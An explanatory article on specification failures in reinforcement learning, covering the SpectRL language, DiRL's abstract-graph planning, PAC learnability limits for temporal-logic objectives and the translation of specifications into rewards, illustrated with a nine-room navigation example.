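# Specification failures in reinforcement learning: why a solvable task can be unlearnable

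## Tasks, specifications and policies in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot or a simulated vehicle, tries actions in an environment. An algorithm (the learner) uses the results to improve the agent's rule for choosing its next action (the policy). Somebody has to state what the agent should achieve, usually through a reward, a number that the agent collects as it acts. Specification-guided reinforcement learning instead uses a specification, a logical formula that each run of the agent either satisfies or violates.

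A learner may never find a policy that satisfies a specification, even when such a policy exists and the specification describes exactly what its writer wants. The cause is often how the writer has set out the task. The target area may include a place with no way out, the shortest permitted route may be dangerous, or a wall may block the path that the formula specifies. A task may also be so long that an untrained agent almost never completes it by chance, which leaves the learner with no success to learn from. These are specification failures, and they are hard to spot by reading the formula because the formula is correct.

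### A map of nine rooms

A small navigation problem introduces the basic concepts. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) puts a simulated robot in a square building of nine rooms, with thick walls between the rooms and doors connecting some of them. The robot starts at a random point in the centre of the bottom-left room, and the room above contains an obstacle with space to drive round it. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) also uses a nine-room building, in which the agent has to visit a region called MID on its way to a region called GOAL. The plan below combines the features of both buildings.

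| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | corner A | | GOAL |
| Middle | obstacle | MID | |
| Bottom | START | | corner B |

Walls block the direct way up from corner B to GOAL. Suppose the agent can get from START to MID through either the room with the obstacle or the room at the bottom centre.

A state describes the situation at one moment. Here it is the robot's position, (x, y). An action is what the agent chooses at each step, in this case a speed v and a direction θ, which take the robot to (x + v cos θ, y + v sin θ) if nothing is in the way. In general, the result of an action is partly random, because wheels slip and grippers miss. The environment therefore has transition probabilities, which give the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. If nothing earlier affects these probabilities, the environment is a Markov decision process,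 the standard model in the field.

The learner does not know the transition probabilities. On the nine-room map, this means it starts without knowing where the walls and doors are, among other things. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the learner's access to the environment as two operations, reset and step. A reset puts the agent back into a starting state. A step takes an action and returns the next state, drawn according to the hidden probabilities. If an action leads through a door half the time, the learner can find this out only by trying the action repeatedly.

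One run of the agent, from a reset onwards, is a trajectory: a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, of states and actions in turn. For a policy π that chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the probability of a particular trajectory is a product:

p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here p is the probability of the starting state and P stands for the transition probabilities. For continuous positions these are densities, but the argument is the same. Learning can change only the π factors, and the building determines the rest.

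In the traditional setting, the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. An agent that reaches a terminal reward of 1 in 15 steps gets 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84, so discounting favours the quicker route. γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the run continues after each step. At γ = 0, the agent maximises only its immediate reward. Runs of a known, fixed length don't need discounting, so γ can be 1.

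### From a sentence to a formula

A specification replaces the sum of rewards with a yes or a no for the whole trajectory. Arriving in 15 steps and arriving in 17 count the same, provided both runs finish in time. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the satisfaction probability, which is the chance that a run under that policy satisfies the specification. Researchers estimate this probability by running the policy many times and counting how many runs succeed. Ambadkar and colleagues use 1,000 runs for each trained policy.

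*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) introduces SpectRL, a small language for such specifications. Its basic unit is the predicate, a true-or-false test on a single state. Each predicate names the set of states in which it is true. "Reach x" is true within distance 1 of the point x, and "avoid O" is true everywhere outside the region O. A predicate can test anything in the state, such as whether a drone has fuel left, and the writer can join predicates with "and" and "or". The learner must be able to evaluate every predicate in every state it meets.

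The writer decides how far each set extends. MID might cover a small disc in the middle of the centre room, the whole room, or the room and part of the corridor beyond. All three are reasonable readings of "the middle room", but a learner can perform very differently depending on which one the writer chooses.

SpectRL builds specifications from predicates with four constructions. In the list, b is a predicate and φ, φ₁ and φ₂ are specifications.

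- "achieve b": at some point the trajectory reaches a state in which b is true.
- "φ ensuring b": the trajectory satisfies φ, and b is true in every one of its states.
- "φ₁ ; φ₂": one can cut the trajectory in two so that the earlier part satisfies φ₁ and the later part satisfies φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂": the trajectory satisfies at least one of the two.

Take the instruction "go to the middle room, then the goal, avoiding the obstacle". In SpectRL it becomes

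(achieve MID ; achieve GOAL) ensuring avoid O

where O is the obstacle. The brackets matter. With "achieve MID ; (achieve GOAL ensuring avoid O)" the agent could drive straight through the obstacle on its way to MID, because the constraint would cover only the second leg. The formula is also more permissive than a casual reader of the sentence might expect. An agent that blunders through GOAL first, then visits MID and then returns to GOAL has satisfied it. And since a long trajectory satisfies a SpectRL specification as soon as some initial stretch of it does, nothing that happens after the arrival at GOAL counts, not even a collision.

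When a task is a sequence of subtasks, the right action can depend on what the agent has already done. Suppose the agent must go from START up to corner A and then back to START. Halfway, in the room with the obstacle, it should drive up if it has not yet been to corner A and down if it has. Its position is the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only the current state cannot choose the right direction in both. Policies for SpectRL tasks may therefore depend on the whole trajectory so far, or on some memory of which subtasks are complete.

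SpectRL is one of several specification languages. Most work uses temporal logic, a family of logics with operators such as "eventually" and "always", which correspond to SpectRL's "achieve" and "ensuring". Guo, Işik and colleagues (2026) observe in *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark for one such logic, that most existing methods learn a policy for a single fixed specification. Newer languages continue to appear. In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) adapt a language of tree-shaped formulas from the monitoring of physical systems. SpectRL's advantage here is that each formula breaks up into simple pieces that one can inspect separately.

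### The abstract graph

The pieces are reach-avoid tasks, which require getting from one set of states to another while staying inside a set of safe states. They are arranged in an abstract graph, a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are regions of the state space. Each edge has a safe set, and an edge from u to u′ represents the task of reaching region u′ from region u without leaving that set. The graph has one initial node, which represents the starting states, and at least one final node.

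Jothimurugan and colleagues give a rule for each construction of the language:

- For "achieve b", draw the initial node, a node for the states where b is true, and one edge between them on which every state is safe.
- For "φ ensuring b", keep the graph of φ and remove the states where b is false from every region except the initial one, and from the safe set of every edge.
- For "φ₁ ; φ₂", drop the initial node of the second graph and connect each final node of the first graph to the nodes that the dropped node used to lead to.
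- For "φ₁ or φ₂", merge the two initial nodes.

In the example, the two "achieve" formulas give START → MID and START → GOAL. Sequencing them removes the second START and places GOAL after MID. The "ensuring" clause then removes the obstacle from the safe set of both edges, and from MID and GOAL if they overlap with it. The result is the chain START → MID → GOAL.

A choice in the task creates a fork in the graph, so the graph for "Go to corner A or corner B, then to GOAL, avoiding the obstacle" has four nodes and four edges, with one path through each corner. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies a SpectRL formula exactly when it follows some path through the graph from the initial node to a final one and respects the safe set of each edge on the way. The graph has at most one more node than the formula has operators.

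This construction uses only the writer's formula, not the transition probabilities. The graph for the fork therefore contains an edge from corner B to GOAL, because the formula allows that route, even though walls block the direct way. Only training shows whether an edge is easy, hard or impossible.

### How DiRL learns from the graph

DiRL, the algorithm in the 2021 paper by Jothimurugan and colleagues, trains a separate policy for each edge and then looks for the best path. For an edge e it uses an ordinary reinforcement learning method to train a small neural network that takes the agent from the edge's start region to its target region inside the safe set. It runs the trained policy many times to estimate the probability P(e) that the policy succeeds, and gives the edge the cost

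c(e) = −log P(e).

An edge that always succeeds has zero cost, and the cost grows without limit as the success probability approaches zero. To complete a path, the agent follows the first edge's policy until it reaches the next region, then switches to the next edge's policy, and repeats this until the path ends. A counter records which edge the agent is on, providing the memory that the there-and-back task required.

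The logarithm is there because shortest-path algorithms add up costs, whereas the chance of completing several legs in a row is a product. For two edges,

c(e₁) + c(e₂) = −log P(e₁) − log P(e₂) = −log (P(e₁) × P(e₂)),

so the path with the lowest total cost is the path with the highest product of success probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers and natural logarithms, that training on the fork gives these results:

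| Edge | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| START → corner A | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| START → corner B | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| corner A → GOAL | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| corner B → GOAL | 0.05 | 2.996 |

The path through corner A has a probability of 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 (a negative log probability of 0.462), while the path through corner B has a probability of about 0.05 (3.047). Corner B is the wrong first step, though it is much easier to reach because no obstacle is in the way. A learner that commits early to the first subtask it masters therefore ends up in the bottom-right room with nowhere useful to go. In the 2021 experiments on a nine-room task of this form with the obstacle present, DiRL was the only method tested that learned to satisfy the specification.

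The probabilities can be multiplied only if P(e₂) is the success rate from the states in which the first policy actually arrives, because the chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given that the first has happened. If the policy for START → MID always enters the centre room by the west door, P(e₂) must be the success rate for MID → GOAL from just inside that door. The average success rate over the whole room could be much higher or much lower. A policy for MID → GOAL that was trained from other starting states may also perform badly from just inside the west door.

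DiRL deals with this by training policies during the search. The search follows Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which starts at the initial node and always processes the lowest-cost remaining node next. When DiRL reaches a node, it runs the policies it has already trained for a path there, collects the states in which the agent arrives, and trains every outgoing edge from those states. On the fork, it first trains both edges out of START. Corner B then has the lowest cost, so DiRL trains corner B → GOAL, with a poor result. Next it trains corner A → GOAL, which makes GOAL reachable at a cost of 0.462. GOAL is now the lowest-cost remaining node and is a final node, so the search stops and DiRL returns the path through corner A. DiRL never trains an edge twice, and in a larger graph it can leave many high-cost edges untrained.

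With the edges trained in this way, Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the specification with probability at least e^(−c), where c is the total cost of the path. This is a lower bound because a run that does not follow the planned path may still happen to satisfy the specification along another path.

The returned path is not guaranteed to be the best available. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the lowest-cost path when edge costs are fixed, but here the cost of an edge depends on how the agent reached its start, and the DiRL paper describes its search order as a heuristic. Each edge policy is also trained only to reach its own target. Training for START → MID ignores which part of MID the agent ends up in, even if some parts are far better places to continue from. DiRL also commits to one path for all runs, although the best plan might send the agent different ways from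 different spots in the same region. In addition, the basic version must be able to restart the simulation from any state it has already seen. Where this is impossible, one can run the earlier policies from the beginning each time and discard the runs that fail to arrive, but this takes more samples.

These gaps did little harm in the published tests. On a larger map of sixteen rooms with all doors open, Jothimurugan and colleagues tried five specifications of increasing length, averaging over ten runs. None of the competing methods succeeded beyond the second. DiRL learned all five, and the number of steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. It also learned them with many of the doors blocked. However, the researchers had made a sensible choice of regions, using the room centres, so the results mostly show what the algorithm can do with a well-designed graph.

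### Which parts can be wrong

Since the success probabilities multiply, the product for a path is never higher than the probability of its worst edge. One badly drawn edge can therefore spoil a specification whose other parts are fine, and if every path to a final node runs through that edge, clever search does not help. Ambadkar and colleagues call a specification coarse when it is logically correct but gives the learner too little guidance, and their method AutoSpec tries to repair such specifications automatically. In terms of the abstract graph, there are five places to look:

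- The target region of an edge may be too wide, so that it takes in states the agent cannot reach, or states it cannot leave again.
- The start region may contain states from which the next region is out of reach, mixed in with others from which it is easy. MID is the target of one edge and the start of the next, so a badly drawn MID can drag down MID → GOAL even when the agent reaches MID every time.
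- The safe region may be too generous. It may include, say, a narrow door in which the agent often comes to grief, when a longer way round would be reliable.
- A waypoint may be missing. An edge that spans half the building asks a single policy to learn the whole journey, where an intermediate region would split it into two shorter ones.
- A route may be missing. If a wall stands between MID and GOAL, the agent might still get there through some other region that the specification already names, but the graph has no edge from MID to that region.

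## When a solvable task cannot be learned

Suppose a learner trains on START → MID → GOAL for a week, and the policy it returns satisfies the specification in 3% of runs. A badly drawn region might be the cause. But perhaps no policy could do better in that building, or perhaps the learner only needed another week. It helps to ask three separate questions:

- Is the task solvable? It is if some policy reaches the required satisfaction probability in this environment.
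- Is the specification learnable in principle? It is if some algorithm comes with a guarantee of finding a near-optimal policy from a bounded number of samples, whatever the environment.
- Is the task learnable in practice? It is if this particular learner finds a good policy within its training budget.

Solvability depends only on the specification and a single environment. Learnability in principle depends on the specification across all possible environments, because the learner does not know which one it is in. Learnability in practice also depends on the learner and the budget.

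A task can be unsolvable before any learning begins. If the only way to GOAL crosses a ledge from which the robot falls half the time, no policy can succeed with probability above 0.5. A task that requires a satisfaction probability of 0.9 is then unsolvable, and even a perfect learner would return a policy that succeeds with probability 0.5.

### What the guarantee promises

The usual guarantee goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It has two tolerances because two things can go wrong. The samples are random, so the learner may have bad luck and see an unrepresentative set of them. And even a representative set gives only estimates of the transition probabilities, so the policy may fall slightly short of the best one. A PAC algorithm must satisfy

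P( V(π) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

for every ε above 0 and every δ between 0 and 1. Here π is the policy that the algorithm returns, V(π) is its satisfaction probability, and V* is the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can reach. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training runs must end with a policy within 0.1 of the best.

The algorithm must do this with a number of samples N that can be calculated beforehand from ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions. N cannot depend on the transition probabilities, since the learner does not know them.

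Such a guarantee can exist and still require too many samples to be useful in practice. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the number of samples for runs of fixed length H grows as SAH³/ε², where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the nine-room building divided into 900 cells, with four moves, 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 900 × 4 × 100³ / 0.1² = 3.6 × 10¹¹ samples, before constants and logarithmic factors. At a thousand samples a second, that is about 11 years. The rate applies to the hardest environment of that size, and an easy building needs far fewer samples, but the formula does not guarantee success for a learner limited to a few million steps.

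### Two buildings that look the same

A task can also be solvable with certainty even though no algorithm is guaranteed to learn it. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved this for most of linear temporal logic (LTL), which is widely used. They showed that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a horizon H such that any two infinite trajectories that agree on their first H steps either both satisfy the formula or both violate it.

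"Reach GOAL within 100 steps" is finitary. "Eventually reach GOAL" and "never enter O" are not, because an agent that has not reached GOAL or entered O after a million steps may still do so later.

The proof uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a room with two jammed doors, one leading to GOAL and the other to a pit with no way out. At each step the agent pushes one of the doors. With probability p the door opens and the agent goes through; otherwise nothing happens. The only difference between the environments is that the east door leads to GOAL in one and to the pit in the other. The specification is "eventually reach GOAL".

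In either building, an agent that keeps pushing the correct door reaches GOAL with probability 1, however small p is, because it has unlimited time, while one that keeps pushing the wrong door never reaches it. More generally, any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, because the agent is pushing either east or west when a door finally opens, and each choice is correct in exactly one building. So if ε is below ½, no policy is near-optimal in both.

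Now consider what the learner can find out from N samples.

1. A push that fails looks the same in both buildings. Until a door opens, the learner has no evidence about which building it is in.
2. The probability that no door opens during training is at least (1 − p)ᴺ.
3. If no door has opened, the returned policy is near-optimal in at most one of the two buildings. In at least one building, therefore, the learner is wrong at least half the time.
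4. In that building, the overall probability of failure is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. The guarantee requires this to be no more than δ.

Taking logarithms, and remembering that log(1 − p) is negative, gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the bound works out as follows:

| Chance that a push opens the door | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.0001 | about 23,000 |
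| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million |

For small p, the bound is roughly 2.3/p. Some N is large enough for any given p, but N has to be chosen without knowing p, and every choice of N is too small for some p.

The bound holds even for a learner that can choose any state and action and sample the result without having to travel there, so poor exploration isn't the cause. In the calculation, the learner can already spend all N samples on pushing doors, which are the only informative samples. The theorem therefore still applies to a learner that can restart the simulation from any state it has seen, as DiRL does.

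To extend the result to every formula that is not finitary, Yang and colleagues show that each one has a pattern of observations that settles it one way if repeated forever. After any number of repetitions, though, the agent can still leave the pattern for a continuation that settles the formula the other way. They build the waiting room from this pattern. For "never enter the pit", the pattern is standing in the room. The formula holds if the agent stands there forever, but the agent can still fall into the pit at any step.

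### Staying safe for ever

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently reached a similar conclusion in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, starting from a safety requirement. Their counterexample amounts to a choice between two rooms. The agent can stay where it starts or move permanently to the other room, and it must never fall through the floor. One room has a sound floor, while the floor of the other gives way with a tiny probability at each step.

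Over an endless run, any fixed risk of falling at each step makes a fall certain. Staying in the sound room therefore satisfies the specification with probability 1, and staying in the faulty room satisfies it with probability 0. Moving the fault from one room to the other barely changes the transition probabilities, but it turns the best policy into the worst. Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if a small enough error in the estimated probabilities reduces performance only slightly, so this safety specification is not robust.

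The impossibility proof uses a fault so rare that, with probability at least 0.9, the floor holds throughout the training samples. Given such samples, a PAC algorithm set to 90% confidence would have to favour the starting room and the other room, each with probability at least 0.8. This is impossible because no policy is near-optimal in both versions, so the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. According to the paper, a modified proof covers reachability, the task of getting to a set of states at some point.

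The theorem of Yang and colleagues goes further, because it rules out a guarantee for each non-finitary formula separately, whereas the argument about the floors shows only that some safety specification has no guarantee. But the argument about the floors does show that "never" is far stronger in a formal constraint than in conversation. A warehouse manager who wants no collisions probably means none this year, and would not care about an error of one in a billion per step.

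### What the experiment measured

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, each combining one of five ways of turning an LTL formula into a reward with one of three standard learning methods. They ran the algorithms on an environment of the two-door kind, using five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and training lengths from 10 to 100,000 samples. For each combination, they trained repeatedly to estimate the probability that the algorithm returns a policy within 0.1 of the best.

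With p fixed, this probability rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as training got longer. With a smaller p, the algorithms needed more samples to reach 0.9. The researchers describe this growth as exponential, but they divided p by about 3.2 from each setting to the next, so a requirement that grew only in proportion to 1/p would also look exponential across the five settings. Results were similar on a grid world in which some cells trap the agent and the others sometimes hold it in place for a step.

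Yang and colleagues had chosen settings that let all 15 algorithms converge within 100,000 steps, and even a formula with no PAC algorithm was learnable in practice when p was 0.001. But a user who does not know p cannot tell which learning curve the training is following. After 1,000 samples, the same algorithm's policy may be almost certainly right or no better than a guess, depending on p.

### What restores a guarantee

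A time limit makes the task learnable because it caps how much a rare event can add to a policy's value. If the agent in the two-door room has only 100 pushes and p = 0.0001, even the best policy succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.01. Picking the wrong door therefore lowers the probability of success by only about 0.01, well within ε = 0.1. The choice of door makes a difference of more than 0.1 only if p is above about 0.001. For any such p, about 2,200 sampled pushes are enough to reduce the risk of a wrong choice to 5%, and this number no longer depends on p.

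The limit changes the task. Without it, the agent could reach GOAL with certainty, but with it and p = 0.0001, even the best policy fails 99% of the time. The learner has a valid guarantee of coming close to that policy, so the task is learnable in principle, but no policy can solve it for any serious threshold.

For finitary formulas in general, Yang and colleagues obtain the guarantee by translating the formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks the run's progress, and attaching a reward to its accepting state. They then apply an existing PAC algorithm for runs of fixed length. The learner has to handle every combination of environment state and automaton state, and in the worst case the number of automaton states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For a length of six, 2 to the power 2⁶ is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Simple formulas have far smaller automata, but a bound this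 large may be useless in practice even though it is finite.

SpectRL tasks are on the learnable side of the theorem because they are judged on runs of a fixed length. But the theorem assumes finitely many states, and the robot in the nine rooms has a continuous position. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed is at least on the order of 1/ε² times the smallest of three quantities, which are Aᴴ (for A actions and H steps), the number of candidate policies, and the number of states times the number of actions. With infinitely many states and no limit on the number of candidate policies, only Aᴴ remains, and for four moves over 100 steps it is about 10⁶⁰. Dividing the floor into cells avoids this figure only by assuming that the robot does about equally well from anywhere within a cell.

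Knowledge of the environment can take the place of a time limit. Suppose an engineer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. A door that can open would then stay shut through 300 pushes with a probability of at most 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%, so if a door does stay shut that long, the learner can conclude that it never opens. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives an algorithm for reachability that needs only such a lower bound and often produces reasonably precise results within minutes. Earlier methods with PAC guarantees had running times longer than the age of the universe, even for a handful of states.

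Knowing the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, is also enough. In the two-door room, the run settles when a door opens, which takes about 1/p steps, so the mixing time roughly reveals p. Alur and colleagues mention another option, knowing which transitions are possible. In the two-door room, a floor plan would show which door to choose without having to push either one first.

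In each case somebody has to supply the missing fact, and the guarantee depends on that fact being correct. If the engineer says 0.01 and the true figure is 0.0001, the learner will give up on a working door after 300 pushes and report with high confidence that it doesn't open.

Another option is to keep the environment unknown but replace the yes-or-no formula with a graded score. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved that a score has a PAC algorithm if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two trajectories that agree for H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted rewards meet this condition. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 917 contributes less than 0.01 in total. "Eventually reach GOAL" does not meet it, because two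 runs can agree for a million steps and then score 0 and 1. However, the guarantee then applies to the new score, and reachability cannot be translated exactly into discounted reward.

### Guessing the missing number in stages

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for cases where the smallest transition probability is unknown. The algorithm starts with a guess and lowers it at each stage. Stage k uses 1/2ᵏ as the assumed minimum probability of any possible transition, and sets both ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. The assumed minimum therefore falls from one half in stage 1 to about a thousandth in stage 10.

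Within a stage, the algorithm simulates many runs, mixing the best actions found so far with random ones, and counts the outcomes. It uses the counts to compute a lower and an upper bound on the success probability from each state. Suppose the learner has tried an action 100 times, reaching GOAL 60 times and a dead end 40 times. At 95% confidence the margin of error is about 0.14, so the algorithm assigns only 0.46 to GOAL and 0.26 to the dead end. This leaves 0.27 unassigned (the figures are rounded). Treating it as failure gives the lower bound, 0.46, and treating it as success gives the upper bound, 0.74.

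If the agent can circle forever between two states, each state's upper bound depends on the other's, and both stay at 1 however much data the agent collects. The algorithm therefore merges such a loop into a single state and gives staying there a value of 0, unless the loop contains a target. Before merging, it uses the guess to check that a missed exit is unlikely, just as the engineer used 0.01 for the doors.

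An example shows why the method works. The algorithm considers only policies that pick one fixed action per state. There are finitely many of these, and for reachability at least one is always optimal. Suppose the best of them succeeds with probability 0.63 and the next best with 0.60, and the environment's rarest transition has probability 0.003. From stage 9 on, the assumed minimum probability and ε are both at most 1/512. The assumed minimum is then below 0.003, so each stage's PAC guarantee is valid. ε is also smaller than the gap of 0.03 between the two policies, so a policy within ε of the best must be optimal. Stage k fails with a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ, and these bounds add up to 1/256 from stage 9 on. So with a probability of more than 99.6%, every policy from stage 9 on is optimal. With probability 1, only finitely many stages produce errors.

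That result answers, for reachability, a question about convergence that Alur and colleagues left open for LTL in 2021. An algorithm from 2024 could already make the success probability approach the optimum in the limit. Palasamudram and colleagues prove the stronger result that, after some finite stage, their algorithm returns only optimal policies.

The algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that stage, because the number 9 was calculated from the probability 0.003 and the gap of 0.03, and the learner is given neither. No stopping rule can make up for this missing information. In a version of the two-door room where neither door ever opens, every policy is equally good, and a rule that always stops will do so after some number of samples, n. If the doors instead open with a probability so small that n pushes almost never reveal it, the rule will almost always stop after the same n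 samples, with a policy that is wrong in one of the two buildings.

Palasamudram and colleagues use the size of the environment to derive the smallest possible gap between the best policy and the rest, but it is tiny. For nine states, four actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, their formula gives about 10⁻⁹⁹, and ε does not fall below that until stage 330.

Good policies appeared much sooner on nine standard benchmarks, most of which model communication and coordination protocols. Each benchmark had ten trials, with a limit of 36 hours on a single processor core. The table gives the best possible probability of reaching the target, the probability under the learned policy, and the stage and sample count at which the policy's performance settled.

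| Benchmark | States | States seen | Best possible | Learned | Stage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Consensus | 272 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| Pacman | 498 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| Firewire | 623 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 3,377,329 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 14.2% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |
| Dining Philosophers | 956 | 46.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
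| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 |
| CSMA | 1,038 | 93.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Rabin | 27,766 | 3.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how many samples the learner needs. Rabin has 27 times as many states as CSMA, but CSMA took more than a thousand times as many samples. On Rabin, the learner found an optimal policy after seeing 4% of the states. Zeroconf doesn't test learning, because the best possible value is essentially zero and any policy will do.

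In Dining Philosophers, the policy was already optimal at stage 2, but the upper and lower bounds on its value began to converge only around stage 16. Between those stages, a user would have had no evidence that the policy was optimal.

The program in these tests also differs from the one in the proof. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical number of simulations per stage "astronomically large", so their code uses a much smaller one. It also detects loops partly by a rule of thumb and stops when the bounds no longer improve by more than a set amount. The benchmarks are evidence that the staged approach is practical on models of this size, but the proof's guarantee does not apply to the code. The method also has to build an explicit model of the environment, and the researchers name model-free learning as the next step. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies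 a model-free method for environments without the troublesome loops.

### What the theorem means for one failed run

The impossibility theorem covers all environments at once. Its proof fixes the number of samples and then chooses a p for which that number is too small. In a real building, p is already fixed. If it is 0.0001, a learner that pushes the doors 10,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing either one open. With 100,000 pushes, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000. The shorter run may well fail, but that would not mean the task is hopeless.

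The theorem can explain a failure only if the specification has no time limit and the outcome depends on an event too rare to have appeared in training. Such an event is hard to rule out from the data alone. If it has not occurred in N attempts, its probability could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. The time limit is easy to check, and most training set-ups have one. For example, a guaranteed algorithm exists for the task START → MID → GOAL on a floor divided into cells with a limit of 200 steps, so the theorem does not explain a learner's failure on that task.

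Alur and colleagues concede that theory and practice differ here. Existing algorithms for logical specifications work well in experiments, even with continuous states, and they suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. The PAC bounds also do not reflect whether a specification is badly written. They depend on the number of states and actions, the horizon, the tolerances and the size of the formula, but not on where the writer has drawn the edge of MID. A version of MID that leads smoothly on to GOAL and one that includes a pit can have the same bound.

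## Turning a specification into a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise reward, and DiRL uses one of them to train the policy for each edge. Someone therefore has to translate the specification into a reward before training starts. Alur and colleagues call a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the specification, whatever the transition probabilities are. Without this property, a learner can maximise the reward perfectly and still produce a bad policy, even if the specification is correct.

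### One point for success

The simplest translation gives a reward of 1 if the run satisfies the specification and 0 if it does not. A policy that succeeds in 80% of runs then gets an average reward of 0.8. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) proves that, for a temporal logic on finite runs, the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the specification, so maximising one also maximises the other.

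The reward has to depend on history. On START → MID → GOAL, the robot should earn the point for reaching GOAL only if it has already been to MID, but an ordinary reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) adds the missing memory with a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. At each step, this reward machine takes as input the labelled regions the robot is in, moves to its next internal state and outputs a reward. Four internal states are enough here: "MID not yet visited", "MID visited", "done" and "failed". The machine outputs 1 when it moves from "MID visited" to "done". If the robot touches the obstacle, the machine moves to "failed", where it outputs 0.

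If the learner treats the robot's position and the machine's state together as one state, the reward is an ordinary reward again and any standard algorithm applies. The machine can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history, so it could reward the third visit to MID but could not count visits without limit.

A visible machine also lets the learner reuse experience. Suppose the robot reaches GOAL before visiting MID. It earns nothing, but one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' methods also computes what the same step would have earned in the state "MID visited", which teaches the learner something about reaching GOAL.

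Another of their methods trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine, with a bonus for completing it. In their example, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. The policy for fetching coffee learns to go to the nearest coffee station, even when a station further away would make the whole trip shorter. The original reward is correct, and the bonus for the subtask causes the detour.

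### What discounting does to the point

Many algorithms discount future rewards, and many training set-ups end a run as soon as it succeeds. As Palasamudram and colleagues point out, a run that first reaches the target at step k then earns γᵏ instead of 1. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and the robot can choose between two routes:

| Route | Satisfaction probability | Steps | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
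| Short and risky | 0.80 | 10 | 0.80 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.72 |
| Long and safe | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 |

The learner chooses the risky route, which fails in one run out of five. More training does not help, because the risky route is the best one for this reward. The safe route scores higher only if γ⁹⁰ is greater than 0.8, so γ must be above about 0.9975. If the safe route took 1,000 steps, γ would have to be above about 0.9998.

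The distortion depends on when the reward arrives. Adalat and colleagues show that discounting doesn't change the ranking of policies if all runs have the same length and the reward comes at the end. With runs of 200 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, discounting multiplies every policy's satisfaction probability by 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134. The safe route then has an expected discounted reward of 0.134 and the risky one 0.107, so the safe route correctly ranks higher. If runs can end early, discounting favours policies that satisfy the formula sooner.

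SpectRL tasks have runs of fixed length, so their specifications can be translated exactly into rewards, either by giving the reward at the end of the full run or by not discounting it. The policy then needs the remaining time as an input, because with 20 steps left only the risky route can still succeed. Adalat and colleagues include the elapsed time in the state for this reason.

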